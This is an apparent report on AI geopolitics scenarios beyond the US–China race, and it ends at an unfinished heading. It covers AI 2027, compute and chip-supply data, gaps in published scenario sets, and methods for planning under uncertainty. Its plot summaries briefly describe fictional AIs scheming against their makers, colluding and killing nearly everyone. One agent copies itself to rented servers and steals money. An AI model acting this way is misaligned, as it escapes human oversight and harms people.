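# AI futures beyond the US–China race: joint governance, middle-power coalitions, stateless developers, divided superpowers, Taiwan crises and nuclear spoilers

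## The two-power race as the standard AI future

In the race scenario, the United States and China compete to lead in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and other actors have little effect. Each country aims to be the first to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built superintelligence, and researchers disagree about whether anyone soon will.

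The best-known account of this race is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published online in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Scenarios, forecasts and branches

A forecast puts a probability on an outcome, for instance an even chance that AI will outperform the best human programmers by 2030. A scenario describes one course of events in detail, so that readers can see how each event affects the next. Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰).

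In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to come true, but that working through specific ones is worthwhile even when a particular one is improbable. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the exercise to the US military's war games over Taiwan, which officers run without thinking any one version of the war likely. Readers easily misread the year in AI 2027's title. For Kokotajlo and his co-writers, 2027 was the mode, the year they thought AI was most likely to match humans across the board. Their medians, the years by which they gave it a 50% chance, were somewhat later.

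The detailed scenarios all share an assumption, so planners who use them rehearse one kind of future repeatedly and never rehearse the others. This is a better criticism of the scenarios than saying that any one of them probably won't happen.

A branch is a course events could take, distinguished from others by who controls advanced AI and how. *AI 2027* has two endings, which differ in whether humans keep control of AI. Both are versions of the race because the same states compete in each.

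### The plot of AI 2027

The story runs in seven steps.

1. From late 2025 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds the world's largest data centres and aims its models at AI research itself. Other companies run three to nine months behind. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes its algorithmic progress 50% faster.
2. In mid-2026 China's leader begins to nationalise AI research around one company, DeepCent, a stand-in for DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others. China has about 12% of the world's compute, the computing capacity (mainly specialised chips in data centres) that trains and runs AI. DeepCent is about six months behind.
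3. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. The US President answers with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both sides move forces around Taiwan.
4. AI takes over the work of AI research. OpenBrain's algorithmic progress runs at four times its unaided speed in March, ten times in June and about fifty times in September with Agent-4, when a year of progress takes a week.
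5. The White House tightens chip export controls and wiretaps OpenBrain's staff. It also draws up plans to take other American companies' data centres for OpenBrain and, as a last resort, to attack Chinese ones. China wants an arms control treaty and its overtures lead nowhere.
6. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against its makers. The government puts its own people beside company leaders on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.
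7. The committee votes 6–4, and the story splits. In the race ending it votes to carry on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the American and Chinese systems arrange a sham peace in 2029 before their joint successor kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to merge the five trailing American companies' projects into OpenBrain. Its share of world compute goes from 20% to 50%, and by April 2028 a committee of executives and officials presides over a superintelligence that appears to obey.

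Other countries mostly look on. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, Britain's AI safety institute never sees the model, and European leaders hold summits demanding a pause. Taiwan matters a good deal, but mainly as the source of the chips.

The writers do not offer the story as advice. They reject many of their characters' choices, and in July 2026 the same group proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Axios reported that part of the plan is to spread power across more companies and countries, unlike in the story.

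### How much of AI the two countries hold

Data on computing capacity support the two-power premise, though the figures in circulation need tracing to their source. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, puts the share of the world's supercomputing capacity hosted by the United States and China at around 90%. That figure probably comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset put about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025. The dataset covers only AI supercomputers and groups them by location, so a machine in Virginia counts as American even if a foreign firm owns it, and anyone with a cloud account may be renting it.

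Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection from a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, gives a newer estimate based on customs and production records. In October 2026, it estimated that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for everyone else. The increase from the earlier study's 10% isn't evidence that the rest of the world is gaining, because that study counted assembled clusters and this one counted chips. By the newer measure, though, the other countries together have more AI compute than China. It is divided among many owners, and American cloud companies may own a good part of it.

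The Chinese figure is also the least certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Counting by owner gives a similar American share but shows that five companies hold most of it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If 660,000 H100 equivalents are a third of China's total, Google has more than twice as much compute as China.

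ECFR counts 73 models from the two powers in 2024 and 13 from everywhere else. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives 40 American, 15 Chinese and 3 European models for the same year. Both counts probably come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, and later counts run higher because Epoch's staff keep adding older systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the usual reference, counted 50 American, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean models for 2025 as of 12 February 2026. South Korea's science ministry has since reported 59, 35 and 8 for the same year, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). A model can qualify as "notable" by being widely cited or historically significant, and many that qualify are nowhere near the frontier. When the writer Dror Poleg weighted the same database by each model's training compute, the United States and China accounted for nearly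 all of the total.

The gap in money is even wider. American private investment in AI was about $286 billion in 2025, while Chinese private investment was $12.4 billion. Brookings, which takes these figures from the Stanford index, warns that the Chinese one leaves out much state-directed funding. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

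The United States is far ahead of China in chips and money, but China's models and researchers put it in the same class. Stanford HAI found that China leads in AI publications, citations and patent grants, and according to Segal, it trains close to half of the world's top researchers. The Chinese state can also direct the country's companies, which is DeepCent's only advantage in *AI 2027*.

### The chip supply chain

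Neither power can make a leading AI chip alone. The work passes through at least five countries.

American firms design most AI chips. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's supply much of the rest. To make the chips, factories need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Japan supplies most of the light-sensitive coatings that take the pattern and many of the wafers beneath them.

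Fabrication happens in Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory placed beside the processor to feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. Advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, is also mainly Taiwanese. The finished chips go into data centres, of which the United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country.

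Exact market shares are hard to find. Closelooknet (2026), an unsigned website, puts the two Korean firms at about 88% of high-bandwidth memory and Taiwan at about three-quarters of advanced packaging, but these figures are rough at best. The general reliance on foreign suppliers is better supported, because Brookings also lists lithography, optics, wafers, materials and memory among the things American companies must buy from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

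Several of these links are chokepoints, steps that few suppliers can perform and that nobody can replace quickly. A chip needs a processor, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits the number of finished chips. China's Huawei designs its own AI chips, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

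The United States also has some control over other countries' links in the chip supply chain, because its export rules cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology. A Dutch or Japanese supplier of that equipment isn't free to sell it wherever it likes.

### Why a lead might grow, and why followers might catch up

Concentration explains who can enter the race, but not why winning it should settle everything afterwards. *AI 2027*, a sceptical review in Inference Magazine, identifies two claims behind that conclusion. The first is that a small gap in capability becomes very large once AI automates AI research. The second is that a gap of that size lets one country dominate all the others.

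The first claim involves simple arithmetic. Kokotajlo and his co-authors define a progress multiplier, *m*: with AI's help, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would otherwise make in *m* weeks. A rival that trails by *T* months is then about *m* × *T* months of ordinary research behind. With a multiplier of 1.5, a two-month lag amounts to three months of research. With a multiplier of 25, it amounts to 50 months, more than four years. The gap is this large even if the follower later makes the same progress at the same speed. In the story the follower is slower. In August 2027 DeepCent's multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25, so each further month adds another 15 months of ordinary research to the gap.

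The scenario allows for two limits on this arithmetic. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress, while the other half comes from more compute. Research also runs into diminishing returns, which slow the leader and can let the follower catch up.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, supports the second claim in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* by comparing superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly. He argues that whoever gets it first has a strong reason to use it at once, and that a rival on course to get it three months later has a strong reason to do something drastic beforehand, such as striking the leader's data centres. Inference Magazine's reviewer doubts that governments would behave like this, because new AI weapons would enter a world that already has nuclear deterrence, and leaders on both sides would see its collapse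 as a danger to themselves. But the reviewer concedes that merely believing in a decisive advantage might be enough to start an arms race.

A more technical objection concerns the feedback loop itself. AI research depends on experiments, which need chips, so even a company with a million tireless programmers has to wait for results. Ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, and a laboratory may have to test a change at ten or twelve sizes before trusting it. Inference Magazine's reviewer therefore expects an AI that outperforms every human coder to speed research up by somewhere between 20% and a factor of three, compared with a factor of four or more in the scenario. Alexander accepts that the need for experiments limits the speed-up, but argues that the gains from faster thinking and better use of the same chips still add up. He adds that most of the AI researchers his group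 surveyed expected at least some speed-up with compute held fixed. Both sides are relying on opinion. If the sceptics are right, the race would be slower, but the country with seven times as many chips would still have seven times the capacity for experiments, and the objection gives no reason to expect new competitors.

The fast-follower reply does threaten the premise. On this view, a lead in AI doesn't last, because rivals study what the leader releases, poach or bribe its staff and reach the same result for less. Recent history supports this. The gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk to 2.7 percentage points, from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023, according to *US vs China*, an unsigned dashboard that credits the Stanford index and the Arena leaderboard, where users vote on competing answers. The figure is second-hand, and users' preferences are a poor test of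 whether a model can do AI research. Still, Chinese companies narrowed the gap with a small fraction of the American compute. Some of their near-frontier models are open-weight, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Brookings notes that this weakens the commercial case for other countries to build their own.

A follower needs something to copy, though. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to the public but holds back Agent-2 in January 2027 to concentrate on its own research. After American agents catch the last Chinese spy that August, DeepCent has to train its own models. All the evidence of quick catching-up comes from years when the leaders sold access to most of what they built and the multiplier was low, so it tells us little about a leader that keeps its best system private and makes progress at 25 times the normal speed.

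The disagreement is therefore about whether rivals can see a model at all, and whether they can copy it faster than its owner can use it to build the next one. If they can do both, a late starter with money and chips may still matter in the 2030s. Otherwise, a third country has to exert its influence before AI research is automated, most obviously through the supply chain.

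## What published AI scenarios include and leave out

Some published scenarios give companies power over governments, and some have Washington and Beijing agree on limits, so they leave out less than critics of the US–China race plot tend to assume. They do leave out a United States or China whose internal divisions decide the outcome, and spoilers, which are states that cannot win the AI race but can do serious damage to those who might.

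Three sets of scenarios by different kinds of author show the pattern. *AI 2027* is a single story with two endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. Brannen's *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, written for OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, sketches four futures over two years. In the table, an actor is "developed" if it makes a choice that changes the outcome and "mentioned" if it appears but makes no such choice. Each *Advanced AI* scenario has its own row because the five differ so much.

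| Scenario | Joint governance | Middle powers | Companies or networks beyond state control | US divided | China divided | Taiwan crisis | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned | mentioned |
| Özcan and colleagues: Plateau | mentioned | mentioned | developed | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Same set: Big AI | absent | mentioned | developed | mentioned | absent | absent | absent |
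| Same set: Diplomacy | developed | developed | developed | mentioned | absent | mentioned | mentioned |
| Same set: Arms Race | developed | developed | mentioned | mentioned | absent | developed | mentioned |
| Same set: Take-off | mentioned | mentioned | developed | mentioned | mentioned | absent | absent |
| *AI Global Scenario-Planning* | absent | mentioned | absent | mentioned | absent | absent | absent |

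Only nine of the 49 cells are "developed", all of them in the European set. AI 2027 includes every kind of actor, but none becomes central to the plot.

Of the actors in this report, published scenarios cover companies best. In Silicon Blackmail, one ending of Big AI, three American firms warn that they may leave the European market if the EU tightens its data rules, and the EU weakens the rules. The firms then make the same threat to several US states. In Plateau, a company publishes a capable model with safeguards against misuse, a research collective removes them, and criminals use the modified model for automated hacking.

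Joint governance also gets substantial attention. In *Diplomacy*, an AI agent copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its maker shuts it down. More than a year later, the most cautious American company says it can no longer make its newest model safe to release and asks both governments for a ban. The two presidents settle for restricting the release of more capable models and banning open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations, but both countries continue development in secret.

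The most active middle powers appear in one ending of Arms Race. China blockades Taiwan and threatens nuclear action, and Washington agrees to a truce that neither side can verify. The EU and several neutral countries send auditors to data centres and chip factories. The auditors gain authority with each new crisis, and the EU eventually wins permission to build its own advanced AI by arguing that it cannot monitor what it doesn't understand.

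The last columns contain much less. Özcan and colleagues cover China's internal politics in one line, in which a more liberal president replaces the Communist Party leadership after AI-controlled drones assassinate leaders around the world. China's government also falls in AI 2027's slowdown ending, but only after the contest is over. In both cases AI causes the upheaval, and no Chinese faction changes the course of AI. In Arms Race, Russia takes more of eastern Ukraine, but this doesn't affect who controls AI.

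Some of these cells could be classified differently. The outcome of AI 2027 depends on a 6–4 vote in an American committee, so a lenient reader might classify American division as "developed" there. It counts as "mentioned" here because no court, state, party or popular movement acts on the split. The EU's retreat in Silicon Blackmail is also a choice with consequences, though it mainly shows how strong the companies are. The sample is small, with three English-language sets and nothing written in Chinese, so a different selection could easily change the totals.

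The scenario sets aren't independent of each other, and they agree partly because their writers read each other's drafts. The Centre for Future Generations consulted AI 2027's Kokotajlo and Lifland, and used their project's estimates as an upper bound for the size of training runs. Daan Juijn, one of the Centre's writers, gave feedback on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later story that opens with a four-way race and was written with Kokotajlo and Lifland's group.

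### How the axes choose the actors

Most scenario sets begin with axes, the uncertain factors on which the scenarios differ. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* uses two: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant developer or many competing ones do the most advanced work. In this framework, an actor matters if it can change the speed or concentration of AI development. A company that publishes its model's weights spreads development, and a treaty slows it down. A political split in Washington would lead to a different scenario only if it changed one of these two factors.

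The chart is based on a procedure called morphological analysis, in which researchers list uncertain factors, combine their possible values in every way and discard the combinations that make no sense. The Centre's staff listed 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations.

Two of the nine directly concern the US–China rivalry: whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese counterpart, and whether both governments have launched very large projects to beat each other. A third concerns a binding agreement among at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU. None covers whether a country that supplies chipmaking equipment withholds it, or whether either superpower is divided at home.

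The original list of 25 factors included a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off chips, the 2024 US presidential election, and a public backlash in which more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens want AI development stopped. The Centre set all three aside as "upstream" because they affect AI mainly by changing other factors on the list. A Taiwan crisis, for instance, reduces the supply of compute and intensifies the rivalry, so keeping it alongside those two factors would count the same effect more than once.

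Favouring the factors closest to the technology over upstream events is a sensible way to keep factors independent, but it is awkward for planners because those are the factors most governments can do least about. A government outside the race has little influence over how fast AI improves or how many developers lead, but it may have considerable influence over upstream events such as changes in chip supplies or a crisis in the Taiwan Strait.

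Besides the axes, criticism and staff judgement shaped the Centre's scenarios. Taiwan returned as an event in the Arms Race story, and the European auditors were added after criticism. The first draft assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the Centre added the ending in which Europe gains power. The staff left out a world of powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse because they considered it possible but less relevant to policy. They also discarded an arms race without automated AI research because they thought governments would not make AI a security priority without it.

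OpenAI's scenarios vary along two axes, compute capacity and AI adoption. Both measure the American position, according to BestHub's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*. The four futures are America's AI Century, Global AI with Chinese Characteristics, The US Standard and China's AI+ World, each named after its winner. Other countries appear as markets, and their choice of supplier is one of the three things Brannen lists to watch. An anonymous commentary published with a copy of the piece argues from a Chinese perspective that Brannen underrates China, and gives China's AI+ World a 40% chance. The commentary itself predicts "a differentiated duopoly", so it also treats the US and China as the two players.

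In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two scenarios for 2028 that differ in whether America has kept its lead. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a republished essay, derives eight worlds from three questions: whether AI is heading for superintelligence, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly, and whether China is really trying to win at the frontier. None of the questions is about Europe, India or Japan, though they might influence the answers.

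The research organisation RAND wrote eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and contrasted centralised with decentralised development. According to a summary by geopolitic.ro (2025), centralised development strengthens the United States in "The New '90s", and decentralised development helps its rivals in "Cold War 2". In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

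### Why the race plot dominates

Critics usually explain the pattern in one of three ways. The simplest is that two players make an easier story. If each actor has two options, two actors produce four combinations and seven produce 128, and a writer has to explain every one that matters. The Centre for Future Generations faced a similar problem with 512 combinations, and aimed for about ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming its readers. Adding one yes-or-no question about chip suppliers would have doubled the combinations to 1,024.

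The second explanation is that the writers are close to the American laboratories. Kokotajlo worked at one, and OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own scenarios. The European set gives some support to this, because its most active middle powers are the EU and Britain. South Korea, despite its memory chips, does nothing in any of the ten endings. Even Europe never uses its control of chipmaking machines. In Arms Race, Washington uses it instead, forbidding European firms to sell tools or parts to China and threatening to withdraw American AI products when Europe objects.

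Companies also gain from race language. In Brunswick Social Value Review's *A Race for the World* (2025), OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that only two countries could build AI at scale. He called the contest "a zero-sum game" in which about $175 billion of infrastructure money would go to either American-backed or Chinese-backed projects. OpenAI wanted investors to fund the American ones. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI likewise warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States. Anthropic's scenarios support tight export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Officials also find the language useful. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, the host says that the Trump administration often uses it to explain its drive for more energy production and less regulation of AI companies.

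Defenders of scenarios about a US–China race can reasonably argue that these two countries get the attention because they have most of the compute. According to an OpenAI paper summarised by Laird (2026) in *AI and International Security*, only the United States and perhaps China can build advanced AI if it keeps needing enormous amounts of compute, but small states and even non-state groups can join in if the requirements fall. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* similarly assumes that superpowers will race unless some international mechanism stops them.

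The reply is convincing about countries that might want to build frontier models, but weaker about countries that can delay models built elsewhere. The Netherlands, for example, could stop selling lithography machines without having large data centres. The reply also explains almost nothing about why the table's emptiest columns are so empty. A divided America would still contain most of the world's AI compute, so this concentration makes its domestic politics more important, and a nuclear-armed state can threaten a data centre without owning one.

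Kokotajlo and his co-authors invited people to challenge AI 2027 and planned to award prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

### Scenarios in government

JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. His answer follows the same reasoning as the race scenario, with two players and one decision, though he could have reached it without reading AI 2027.

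Other governments have taken part in scenario work directly. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, developed its *AI National Security Scenarios* from an exercise in spring 2025. It ran the exercise with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The British government produced AI scenarios for 2030, and according to the Centre for Future Generations it used morphological analysis too.

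Officials read scenarios and sometimes help to write them, but it is much harder to establish whether the scenarios change policy. American officials have their own reasons to talk about a race. In a clip that Brookings played, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", at a time when his administration already wanted more power stations.

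## How to tell whether an unwritten future is worth planning for

For a government or company, the value of planning for an unfamiliar future depends on how likely that future is, how much preparation would save if it happened, and how much preparation would waste if it didn't. Probability alone is a poor guide because some likely futures call for nothing new and some unlikely ones justify a cheap precaution.

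### Planning value and its threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a branch occurs by some date. *D* is the loss a planner avoids by having prepared, if the branch occurs, after subtracting the price of the preparation. *C* is the cost of preparing if the branch doesn't occur. Then:

planning value = *pD* − (1 − *p*)*C*

Preparing pays when this is above zero, which means that *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*C* + *D*) > *C*, and dividing by *C* + *D* gives the threshold:

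*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a medium-sized country's hospitals and tax offices run on one American company's AI model, and in the branch under study the company cuts them off. Without preparation the country would lose $50 billion. Keeping a backup system ready would cost $2 billion and reduce the loss to $8 billion. Preparing therefore saves 50 − 8 − 2, or $40 billion, if the cut-off comes, and wastes $2 billion if it doesn't. With *D* = 40 and *C* = 2, the threshold is 2/42, or just under 5%. A minister who puts the chance at 10% should buy the backup, because its planning value is $2.2 billion. At 3% the value is about −$0.7 billion, so the minister should not buy it.

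The table compares this branch at 10% with two others, also invented. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Branch | *p* | *D* | *C* | Threshold | Planning value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, but the planner would do nothing differently | 60% | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| Unlikely, with a cheap hedge | 10% | 40 | 2 | 4.8% | 2.2 |
| Unlikely, with an expensive hedge | 10% | 40 | 10 | 20% | −5 |

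The 60% branch is six times as likely as the others, but this planner gains nothing from studying it because their existing plans already suit it. Someone else could still gain a great deal. The Centre for Future Generations used a similar test when its staff drew up the first list of factors for their scenarios, keeping a factor only if a change in it could alter large decisions, such as where billions of dollars of AI investment go.

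*D* is the loss that the preparation would avoid, which may be a small part of the total. If a war would cost a country $4 trillion and a $2 billion stockpile would save it $5 billion, *D* is $5 billion and the threshold is 29%. If *D* were the full $4 trillion, the threshold would be 0.05%, and almost any story would qualify. Describing a worse catastrophe therefore doesn't lower the threshold unless the preparation would also prevent more of the loss. Most inflated claims about unlikely disasters fail here, because the people making them describe the disaster at length and hardly mention what the money would do about it.

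The formula also treats a $40 billion loss as twenty times as bad as a $2 billion one. A government that would be ruined by the larger loss can reasonably pay for protection even below the threshold, just as homeowners buy fire insurance.

### Preparing now or waiting

Planners can often wait to prepare until they see a signpost, an observable event that makes the branch more or less likely and arrives early enough to act on. Suppose the country in the example would get a year's warning of a cut-off, and a backup started at the warning would save $30 billion instead of $40 billion. Starting today gains only $10 billion more than waiting if the branch occurs, and still wastes $2 billion if it doesn't, so the threshold for starting today rises to 2/12, or 17%. At a probability of 10%, waiting is worth $3 billion, compared with $2.2 billion for starting today.

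This assumes that the signpost never gives a false alarm and that someone is watching for it. It also depends on warning time, the interval between the signpost and the damage. If the backup takes three years to build and the warning comes one year ahead, waiting may save very little. A branch with a long warning time can therefore have high planning value and still need nothing this year except someone to monitor it.

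### When nobody can state the probability

Many AI futures have no published forecast, and experts disagree about how events would unfold as well as how likely they are. RAND calls this "deep uncertainty", meaning that people do not know or do not agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. The Centre for Future Generations considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it, so that policymakers would think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it. That is sensible for starting a discussion, but a finance ministry dividing a fixed budget among the scenarios will weight them anyway, probably without writing the weights down.

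RAND's researchers have developed two methods for this situation. The older, assumption-based planning, served mainly the US Army's medium- and long-term planning, according to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. It begins with a plan that already exists, and Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divides the work into five steps:

1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
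2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it, as The Lateral Lens, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains. It is vulnerable if plausible events could break it.
3. Choose signposts that would show it starting to fail.
4. Take shaping actions, which help to keep it true or steer how it changes.
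5. Take hedging actions, which limit the damage if it fails anyway.

The country with the American model assumes that its supplier will keep selling. That assumption is load-bearing, because hospitals would have to change their systems if it failed, and vulnerable, because a new export rule could end the sales. A draft of that rule would be a signpost. Negotiating a long notice period into the contract would be a shaping action, and the backup is a hedge.

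No step requires putting a number on the cut-off. The two tests in step 2 roughly replace the formula, since an assumption that isn't load-bearing has a *D* of zero and one that isn't vulnerable has a negligible *p*. The method is especially good at finding assumptions that people no longer notice. According to RAND's summary of *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), unwelcome surprises often come from an assumption that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. "Only two countries matter" could easily be such an assumption in a ministry whose staff have read only race scenarios. The method's weak point is the word "plausible", because a thorough team can find dozens of plausible ways for a plan to fail and the method offers little help in deciding which to prepare for.

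Robust decision making uses computers to examine far more futures than a team could discuss. It grew out of work in the early 1990s by Lempert and Popper, who were separately studying climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. The aim is to find actions to take now that would do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in a very wide range of futures. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four stages. Planners and analysts set out the goals and options, then model each option under a great many combinations of conditions. They search the results for conditions the failures share, and weigh the benefits of changing the plan against the drawbacks. Then they revise the plan and repeat the cycle. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to choosing a mix of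 munitions.

The same idea works informally. The technology publisher O'Reilly imagines one future in which AI transforms the economy within the decade and another in which it spreads slowly, as earlier technologies did, and looks for strategies that suit both. It suggests, for example, using small models that run locally. A firm that can do 80% of its AI work on laptop-grade chips has some protection if electricity for data centres runs short, and its computing is efficient even if there is no shortage.

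Planners looking for robust options still need probabilities. A common way to compare options without them is by regret, the gap between the result a planner gets and the best result available in that future. In the backup example, the minister's worst regret is 40 without the backup and 2 with it, so a minister who wants to keep the worst regret small will buy it. A minister following this rule would buy the backup even if the chance of a cut-off were one in a million.

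The threshold helps here because judging whether a probability exceeds it is easier than estimating the probability itself. Two advisers who put the chance of a cut-off at 8% and 40% disagree on the figure, but both put it above the 5% threshold, which is all the minister needs to know. Their disagreement would matter only if the threshold fell between their estimates. In that case, the planner could look for a cheaper hedge or pay for a better forecast.

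For the politics of AI, the threshold and the list of assumptions are more useful than the full computer method. Robust decision making needs a model that connects actions to results, and nobody has a tested model of how Beijing would respond to a chip embargo or how American voters would react to mass unemployment.

### What scenarios do to judgement

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that by 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used scenario exercises. They searched for experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement and found three, all on students. Using scenarios made MBA students less confident in their forecasts in one experiment and psychology undergraduates more confident in another. In the third, scenarios made people less influenced by how a question was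 worded.

The most worrying result comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had spent two decades measuring the accuracy of political experts. He asked experts to imagine ways in which Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they must if exactly one outcome can happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%, according to the economics blog Econlib (2006).

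LeCompte reports in his review *Expert Political Judgment* that scenario exercises inflated probability estimates more when a scenario was more detailed, and when it described change rather than the status quo continuing. The exercises also inflated experts' estimates more than those of well-informed amateurs. Tetlock calls open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas "foxes" and those who apply one big theory to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but they made larger errors in these exercises. When they learned that their probabilities didn't add up to 100%, foxes tended to keep the relative weights they had formed during the exercise, while hedgehogs went back to their original estimates.

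It is less clear whether the exercise made forecasts less accurate. Econlib says that it did, while LeCompte calls the evidence limited. Canada did not break up, so anything that raised the experts' estimates of a break-up would have made them less accurate, and the result might have been different for another country. But the total of 158% is a mistake regardless of what happened in Canada.

The conjunction fallacy is a related error, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, even though adding an event can never make a story more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who named it, tested professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group, asked for the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and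 a break in relations, gave higher estimates. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

Errors of this size can reverse a planning decision. If a minister's considered estimate of the chance of a cut-off is 4%, the $2 billion backup isn't worth buying. Inflating that estimate in the same proportion as the Canadian ones would raise it to 6.3%, above the threshold for buying the backup, even though the minister had learned nothing new about the supplier.

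Phadnis and colleagues tested whether scenarios change planners' advice. They ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, where executives, officials and other specialists assessed roads, ports and railways with the next thirty years in mind. The participants gave their views before seeing any scenario. At the first two workshops, they answered again after working through one scenario, which the researchers had assigned at random within each profession, and once more after discussing all the scenarios.

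After using several scenarios, participants at a seaport had revised 198 of 285 judgements (69.5%), but their average confidence had moved only from 0.811 to 0.814. A single scenario tended to shift opinions towards investments that were useful in it and against those that were wasteful. When participants changed their minds about an investment their group had found useful in the scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% of changes overall. For investments the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. People who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements, compared with an average of 71%.

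The third workshop dealt with flexibility. Before the workshop, 65% of the 27 experts' recommendations were for the least flexible option, committing money to specific projects. Afterwards, that share fell to 50%, while support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

The workshops had no control group, because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice, so the day's discussion alone could have changed people's minds. The participants had also voted on each investment's usefulness just before answering the questionnaire, and some may have wanted their answers to match their votes. No one knows yet whether the new opinions were better, since the thirty years aren't over. Still, the single-scenario result is a reason to worry about officials who have read several versions of the US–China race and no other futures. Showing them other futures may make their plans more flexible,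 but Tetlock's result suggests that it will also make those futures seem likelier than they are.

### Vivid branches and their probabilities

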